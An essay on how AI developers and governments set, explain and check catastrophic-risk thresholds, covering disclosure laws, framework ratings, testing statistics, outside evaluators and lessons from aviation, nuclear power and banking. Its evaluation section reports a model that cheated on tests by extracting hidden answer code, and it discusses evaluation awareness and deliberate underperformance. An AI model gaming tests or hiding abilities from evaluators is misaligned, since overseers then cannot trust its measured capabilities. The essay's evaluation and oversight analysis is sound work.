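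Under SB 53, some information also goes only to officials. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It must publish a report only when it deploys a model, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff need not publish a report on it. Reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But from January 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly reports on them (Fisher Phillips, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*).

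California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the law with letting the public and independent experts criticise company practices, but objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

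### How well companies explain their thresholds

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, which also produced the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

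Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. On consulting the public, one company scored 10 per cent and the rest scored zero. Some had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

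Companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. One that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on the part of the assessment that covers thresholds, compared with 75 per cent on governance. Companies can copy audit committees from banks, but none has yet published a good example of how to explain a tolerated risk.

These scores have limits. SaferAI graded the companies against its own standard, which it based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. It assessed documents instead of conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks.

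The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) has more recent ratings, but they cover much more than thresholds. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of academics and governance experts graded eight companies using public documents and survey answers from five of them, according to Fortune (2025). Few grades rose above a C. The *AI Safety Index* concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

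Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

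The grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military work, so the reviewers' comments on thresholds are more useful here than the rankings. They found that the newer frameworks were more complete but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision-making authority. They advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Four companies still needed to publish a full framework, and two of these, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised one in Seoul.

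The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its own method is not fully open. Each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Still, its panel and SaferAI used different methods and both found too few measurable thresholds.

### Objections to explaining more

A company can publish most of the six answers with little risk of helping an attacker. Knowing that it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, for example, does not show anyone how to build a pathogen. But a description of each step towards a weapon, or of the exact test a classifier fails, may help a terrorist more than a voter. The company can publish the limit, the reasons for it and a general account of the evidence, and put the scenarios and test questions in a confidential annex for the regulator.

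Existing law already allows most of this arrangement. The best version would combine the Code's full report to officials with California's rule that a company must describe and justify what it has removed. Lawmakers should be more sceptical when a company withholds information for commercial reasons than when it does so because publication would be dangerous. A company may have good reason to protect a test method that took years to develop, but it has little claim to treat the amount of danger it imposes on other people as a trade secret.

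Numbers can also make risk estimates look more precise than they are. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. A society can still choose an exact limit, such as 1 in 10,000, just as it can choose a speed limit, even if nobody can measure a model's risk that finely.

The explanation also has to cover how the company handles uncertainty in its estimate. Suppose a company's best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 20,000 per year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000. The model passes if the company compares its best estimate with the limit, but fails if it uses the top of the range, which is five times the limit. The Code requires developers to include a safety margin for this uncertainty and to justify it. The public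 summary could include the range and the margin.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may be punished for being honest about the risk they accept. A company that writes "we accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of thousands of deaths" can expect to have that sentence quoted in headlines and perhaps to a jury. A competitor may run a greater risk, call it "acceptable" and attract no attention, so companies have little reason to be the first to publish a number.

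A legal duty on every large developer to state its tolerance would remove most of this disadvantage. Aviation has stated its tolerance publicly for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues calculate is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If aircraft failed at exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would still average one catastrophe every 20 years.

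Lawmakers could also restrict what a published limit proves in court. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a law could treat publishing a limit the same way while still letting victims argue that the limit was too high. But the law should not protect companies from public anger, because the purpose of explaining a limit is to help people understand it, even if most of them then reject it.

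### What governments should explain

An agency that sets a threshold should answer the same six questions. It has even less excuse than a company for being vague, because the case for letting it decide depends on voters being able to judge the decision. It should also publish the main objections it received and its replies, so that people can see whether one group had too much influence. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, complains that the final round of work on the EU Code focused on the companies that provide the models. An account of what changed in that round, and at whose request, would help readers judge whether those companies weakened the Code.

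When an agency restricts a model because it believes the model has exceeded a threshold, it should tell the public which model and threshold are involved and what kind of evidence it has. It should also explain why it is not restricting similar models, what the developer could do to end the restriction, and when officials will review it. In an emergency, it could publish this information a few days after it acts.

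Officials may need a confidential annex more often than companies do, because their evidence can come from spies. They should also have to justify that secrecy. California's constitution offers a modest precedent by requiring legislators who restrict access to official records to adopt findings that identify the interest they are protecting and why it needs protection. They did so for SB 53, according to the bill digest on Plural, a site that tracks legislation. An agency that withholds evidence about a model could publish a similar finding and show the evidence to a court or a legislative committee, so that someone outside the agency can challenge it.

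## How can anyone check whether a threshold has been crossed?

A limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a developer promises, as in the invented rewrite of OpenAI's threshold, that none of its models will add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack. To hold the developer to that promise, someone would have to check whether the model has the dangerous ability, whether the safeguards stop people from using it, and whether the remaining risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 per year.

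Campos and colleagues explain that, for a given limit on risk, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, so anyone who knows the limit and the model's ability can work out how strong the safeguards must be. But evaluators have less evidence about safeguards than about ability, and least about the remaining risk. They can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds, but they can test its safeguards only against attacks they think of. They cannot observe the remaining risk, because it concerns disasters that have not happened.

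### What a run of failures shows

Suppose evaluators ask a model 60 times to complete a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. At 95 per cent confidence, the evaluators can rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore given by:

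(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.05

The model might still succeed about once in every 20 tries. For other tests in which a model never succeeds, the upper limit on its success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 trials without a success. If the model succeeds once, they need about 4,700 trials.

METR's standard measure of software ability uses about 1,000 test runs per model, which typically take at least one to two weeks to complete and check, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

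The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. METR runs each model six times on each task, so 60 failures might come from only 10 tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If a model's result on a task never varied, the 60 failures would count as only 10 trials, and the model's success rate on tasks of that kind could be as high as 26 per cent.

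Mistakes in a test matter more as the threshold gets stricter. In January 2026, METR estimated that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each difficulty band to find out what a model can do 99 per cent of the time. For the result to be reliable, far fewer than 1 in 100 of those tasks can be broken or unfair. If 2 per cent were broken, a perfect model would score 98 per cent and appear to miss the 99 per cent standard.

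Even a proven failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a safeguard. If each try is independent, an attacker has a roughly even chance of getting past it within 700 tries, unless the company notices and closes the account.

### When models outgrow the test

A model can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR tests each model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's length. A developer could base a threshold on this measure, for example by adding safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, or a week of expert work.

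In 2026 nobody could have checked that threshold reliably. METR (2026) reported in February that leading models completed so many of the tasks in its expanded set that the test could barely tell the models apart. The set had only about 230 tasks, and none took an expert more than 30 hours, according to METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

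Shorter time horizons are uncertain too, often by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the figures for recent models by up to 35 per cent. Longer tasks would help, but METR measures the length of most tasks by hiring professionals to attempt them, which would take a month for each attempt at a month-long task.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the answers. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, so a long time horizon does not show that a model could carry out a research project of the same length.

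### Why a model may do better in use than in a test

A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may have it too if the evaluators did not get the best out of it. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and evaluators can improve it by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, allowing it more attempts or training it further. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warns that such enhancements make current test results hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. An attacker who uses the model six months after the test may have better tools than the evaluators had. Even a well-funded developer can fall short on elicitation, as Anthropic did when it left out some basic techniques in the first year of its policy.

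A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It could then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, or deliberately fail a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

METR saw signs of this awareness when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) reports that the model reasoned about the test environment, and that METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

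METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

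METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model appeared to cheat less, it might have learned to behave or only to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### A trial with real people

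A human uplift study avoids some of these problems by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

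For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Scientists commonly use this virus in gene therapy. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The researchers had planned the trial around expected rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

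Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the main result, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to raising it by about 160 per cent.

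The trial may understate how much the models could help a more skilled user. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and models have improved greatly since 2025. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

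Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards when a model gives novices "significant uplift". One reader could conclude from the main result that the models gave no uplift, while another could point to the 1.4 and call a 40 per cent increase significant. The trial cannot settle this, and a larger one might not either, because they disagree partly about what "significant" means.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

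Evaluators usually test safeguards by red-teaming, or attacking them as an adversary would. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can be bypassed. In the autumn of 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring also found some.

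If the testers had found nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers. People also use a model in more ways than any team can try. The rule for independent trials doesn't solve this, since 3,000 failed attempts using familiar tricks reveal little about a new one.

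A safeguard can also work in the laboratory but be missing in practice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers*, a blog post on the company's report. The company then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Finding the gap required checking whether the classifiers were switched on everywhere they should have been, which more thorough testing of the classifiers themselves would not have revealed.

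For the third check, evaluators have almost no successful attacks to count. In the worked example at the start, the safe limit for each attempted attack was a 3 in a million chance of success. To confirm directly that the chance is within this limit, evaluators would need about a million attempts without a success. Instead, they have to break an attack into steps, estimate the chance of each, and combine the results.

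Experts supply many of these estimates. Campos and colleagues suggest a survey in which cybersecurity experts decide which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. This would give the model's score on those tasks a clear meaning, but that meaning would depend on the experts' opinions, which would not have been tested with actual criminals.

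In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

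METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model could automate an important field. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence when a model has been in use for months, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model would not have that evidence.

### Who does the checking

Developers do most of the checking, since they have the model and all the records. Outsiders may be better placed to report an unwelcome result, but they usually have less access to both. The table compares the main options.

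| Who checks | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | None, since it profits from releasing the model | It chooses what to publish, apart from what the law requires |
| An auditor the developer pays | Whatever the contract or the law provides | It may want the developer's business again | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | It takes no payment, but Anthropic chose it | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact some information |
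| The UK's AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | It has no commercial stake, but it answers to a government and needs the developer's cooperation | It has published results |
| The EU's AI Office | It can request access by law, and a developer that refuses faces fines | It has no commercial stake, but may face political pressure | It acts as a regulator and must protect confidential information |

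#### Paid auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo outside audits starting in 2028. A yearly audit will catch a company that routinely ignores its own procedures, but it may come too late for a particular model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a yearly auditor could easily arrive after customers had been using a model for months.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A registry can help people identify auditors and, if its rules allow, exclude those who do poor work. It does not give auditors access to a model or a clear threshold to audit against. Singer and colleagues think California will have to strengthen its whole system for evaluating AI.

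Neither law removes the auditor's interest in keeping a client. The state could choose the auditor, or make companies change auditors every few years. Federal lawmakers are considering bills that would require continuous independent evaluation, according to the Associated Press. That would suit AI better than a yearly audit, but only if there were enough qualified people to do it.

#### Embedded evaluators

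Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, broader access in October 2026. Six METR employees now have offices, computers and access to internal systems at the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on risk.

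Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand that METR remove information in certain narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms). METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

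These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI did not use this right to change METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could veto another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published five days after the new arrangement became public. The reviewers note that Anthropic made no redactions and that they based the review only on the company's internal report.

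METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it does not need developers' fees. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company, and the METR team embedded there may not share its work with the rest of METR (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

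METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Banks can't refuse their examiners, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably withdraw the invitation unless a law prevented it.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some important ones unread. Krell's firm sells security services, but his argument is hard to dispute. If an evaluator has time to examine only a tenth of a company's systems, finding no problems there is weak evidence about the rest.

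#### What redactions cost

Outsiders may still have to take a lot on trust, even after an independent investigation. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

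Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is a good one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is better only if METR is competent and independent. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the redacted details.

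#### State institutes

Government testers don't sell AI models and can draw on secret intelligence about attackers. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they found that some jailbreaks got answers the safeguards should have blocked. The companies had agreed to such tests voluntarily. Doubts about the American centre's funding and independence have grown since.

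A law that grants a right of access also has to make clear what access means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that involves. Evaluators who can only send questions to a finished model may be unable to tell whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. They have a better chance if they can also read the model's reasoning, switch off its safeguards and train it further.

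### How the wording decides what anyone can check

Even an evaluator with full access needs a threshold precise enough to test. The table shows how much this precision matters by applying three possible thresholds to the main result of the biology trial. In that trial, the AI group was an estimated 0.79 times as likely as the other group to complete the core tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

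| Safeguards apply if AI makes a novice ... | What the trial shows |
|---|---|
| significantly more likely to succeed | Nothing definite, because readers can disagree about "significantly" |
| at least 3 times as likely to succeed | The models probably fell short, because 3 is above the interval |
| at least 1.2 times as likely to succeed | The answer is unclear, because 1.2 is inside the interval |

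A threshold has to be a precise number that a realistic test can detect. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of that rate at the standard 5 per cent significance level, and about 12,000 to detect a 20 per cent relative increase. If a 20 per cent increase is the most that society can tolerate, raising the threshold just to make it easier to test would be wrong. Evaluators would instead need another kind of evidence, such as novices' progress on the individual steps of the task.

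The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has the same cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read the longer investigation and Anthropic's policy, went further. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the models seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

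METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If "dramatic" acceleration means twice as fast, the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the interval includes values on both sides. Anthropic's progress has passed a threshold of 1.4 times but not one of 3 times. An evaluator would also have to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR attributed most of it to AI, but readers cannot fully check its reasons.

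Anthropic's policy does not require a full external review unless a model has crossed this threshold. The company decides for itself whether that has happened, so it also helps decide whether anyone else must check its work. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared.

An official threshold can be just as hard to check. No test can show whether a risk is "unreasonable", the word New York first chose, or "imminent", the word in Anthropic's draft bill.

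The wording should also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities, in effect requiring evidence that the model was safe. Kasirzadeh recommends a similar approach for the highest levels of danger. A weak test could then delay a harmless model, but this gives the developer a reason to pay for a bigger and better trial. If an inconclusive result counts as a pass, the developer benefits most from a small trial that is unlikely to find anything.

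## How could companies and governments share the task?

Setting and applying a risk threshold involves several jobs that different people can do: deciding how much risk is tolerable, working out which abilities would push the risk above that level, testing each model and acting on the results. Aviation, nuclear power and banking have each divided similar jobs between companies and regulators, and each has had failures that AI lawmakers could learn from.

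### Aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a safe landing. European guidance explains where the number came from. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they allowed a chance of 1 in 10 million per hour for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it:

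1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The limit therefore applies to each kind of fault separately.

The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the limit. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check this work on the agency's behalf. Less serious failures have looser limits. A fault that greatly increases the crew's workload but does nothing worse is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Someone therefore has to classify each failure by severity to know which limit applies.

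Boeing misjudged one of these classifications on the 737 MAX. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within seconds, so it did not class the failure as catastrophic and the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

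The limit was strict enough, but the company's own classification kept it from applying. An official threshold for AI could fail the same way if the developer alone decided whether its model had reached it, as Anthropic now does for CB-2. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of critical design features. An AI regulator could similarly let developers run the tests but make the final decision about a model's level itself.

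AI regulators could not derive a limit the way aviation regulators did, because they have no comparable record of catastrophes. They would also have less chance to correct a mistake. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, which prevented further crashes while Boeing fixed the design. But withdrawing an AI model would not stop an epidemic that someone had already started with its help.

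### Nuclear power

American utilities ran commercial reactors for nearly thirty years before their regulator stated how safe a reactor should be. Until then, the regulator mostly specified equipment and procedures, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to write an explicit safety policy. It proposed safety goals in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983, and adopted the final version in August 1986.

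Under one of these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that an average person living near the plant already faces. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was:

0.1 per cent of 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. The commission could look up how many people died in accidents, but it had to choose the 0.1 per cent figure.

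Nobody can observe a risk that small directly, so engineers use a stand-in. They aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. The operator estimates this chance by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, and the regulator can review the estimate. Koessler and her co-authors propose a similar step for AI, using a dangerous ability as the stand-in.

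Independent reviewers found that the first large study of reactor risk, published in 1975, had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. The commission's 1986 safety goals had limited force because it did not make them a condition of each plant's licence.

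The comparison between nuclear safety goals and AI thresholds is weakest for deliberate attacks. The commission left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk, so the goals offer no method for estimating how many people will attempt an attack. Most AI thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks concern this kind of deliberate misuse. The nuclear goals fit the risk of a model escaping human control better, but engineers have data on how often a type of valve sticks, and nobody has similar data on how often a model deceives its developer.

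### Banking

Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold, and countries write these standards into their own rules. In 1996 the committee allowed banks to estimate their trading risks with their own models, and in 2004 it extended this approach to loans.

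Bank regulators kept control of how much risk to tolerate. For loans, a bank's capital should be enough to cover its losses in all but 1 year in 1,000. The bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, using a model that supervisors must first approve, and an official formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement.

A bank that reports lower risk can hold less capital, which usually raises the return to its shareholders. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used data on German loans to show that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. When the Basel Committee had banks assess the same hypothetical loans in 2013, their estimates differed enough to move a typical capital ratio of 10 per cent by up to 2 percentage points in either direction.

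In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor. A bank may still use its own model, but the result cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what a simpler official method gives. Suppose a bank's risky assets come to $100 billion under the official method and $50 billion under the bank's model. At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the bank would have to hold $4 billion if it used its model alone. With the floor, it has to hold 8 per cent of $72.5 billion, or $5.8 billion.

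Regulators could require a minimum level of screening and security for any AI model that gives novices serious help with a weapon. This minimum would apply even if the developer estimated that the remaining risk was tiny, but the developer's estimate could justify stronger safeguards.

Supervisors can check banks' risk models against thousands of defaults, and it still took years to establish that the models understated risk. An AI developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe could be wrong for much longer without anyone noticing, which makes a floor more useful for AI than for banking. Safeguards on an AI model can also only prevent harm, so if they fail, the public has nothing like a bank's capital to cover the losses.

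### Four ways to divide the work

#### The government sets the tolerated risk

A government could state how much added risk it will accept, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and let developers work out which model abilities would push the risk above that limit. Elected representatives would then make the value judgement, and the developers, who know the models, would do most of the technical work.

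The banks' record suggests that developers would choose convenient assumptions. In the earlier bioweapons example, assuming 50 attempted attacks a year instead of 500 meant that a model could give attackers much more help and still be acceptable. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

The government could remove most of this freedom by having its security services estimate the number of attempts and the baseline chance of success, then publishing both figures for all developers to use. Developers would still measure how much their models help, and any differences between their thresholds would then come from the models or the tests.

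#### Companies propose and a regulator approves

Britain regulates offshore oil and gas this way. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government began requiring each operator to write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough. The operator cannot run the installation until the regulator accepts the case.

An AI developer would submit its thresholds and its reasons for them to the government, then wait for an answer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each developer also sends its framework to the AI Office, but doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

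If companies proposed thresholds for a regulator to approve, the regulator would not have to devise them itself, and companies with different models could propose different tests. But a regulator that negotiates separately with five companies may accept five different levels of risk. It is also likely to use each company's proposal as the starting point. Publishing each decision with the reasons for it would help, because a company that wanted looser terms than its rivals would have to explain why.

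The approval process also needs a rule for late decisions. If developers must wait for an answer, an understaffed regulator can keep a safe model off the market for months. Letting developers release a model once a deadline passes avoids that delay, but it means an understaffed regulator approves models by default.

#### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that miss the target.

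Unlike Ball's voluntary scheme, this plan makes regulation compulsory and has officials set the target. It works best when they can measure the result. A government that wanted fewer deaths from self-driving cars could count the deaths under each private regulator. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the target is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and one lax regulator lets its clients run a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance that ten years pass without a disaster among its clients is:

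(1 − 1/1,000)^10 ≈ 99 per cent

A private regulator that meets the government's risk target would have a 99.9 per cent chance of overseeing ten years without a catastrophe. One that allowed ten times as much risk would still have about a 99 per cent chance, so their records would almost certainly look the same. To catch the lax regulator before a catastrophe, officials would have to examine its methods, which requires much of the expertise they hoped to get from the private sector.

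#### Principles that become rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) considers how specific regulation should be. A principle might require developers to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, while a rule might specify the test that a safeguard must pass. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but a badly chosen rule can be useless or harmful. The paper recommends that policymakers start mostly with principles, have a regulator closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as knowledge grows.

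New York's original ban on "unreasonable" risk was a principle of this kind, but the state lacked the expert agency that the paper's plan depends on to make such principles more specific.

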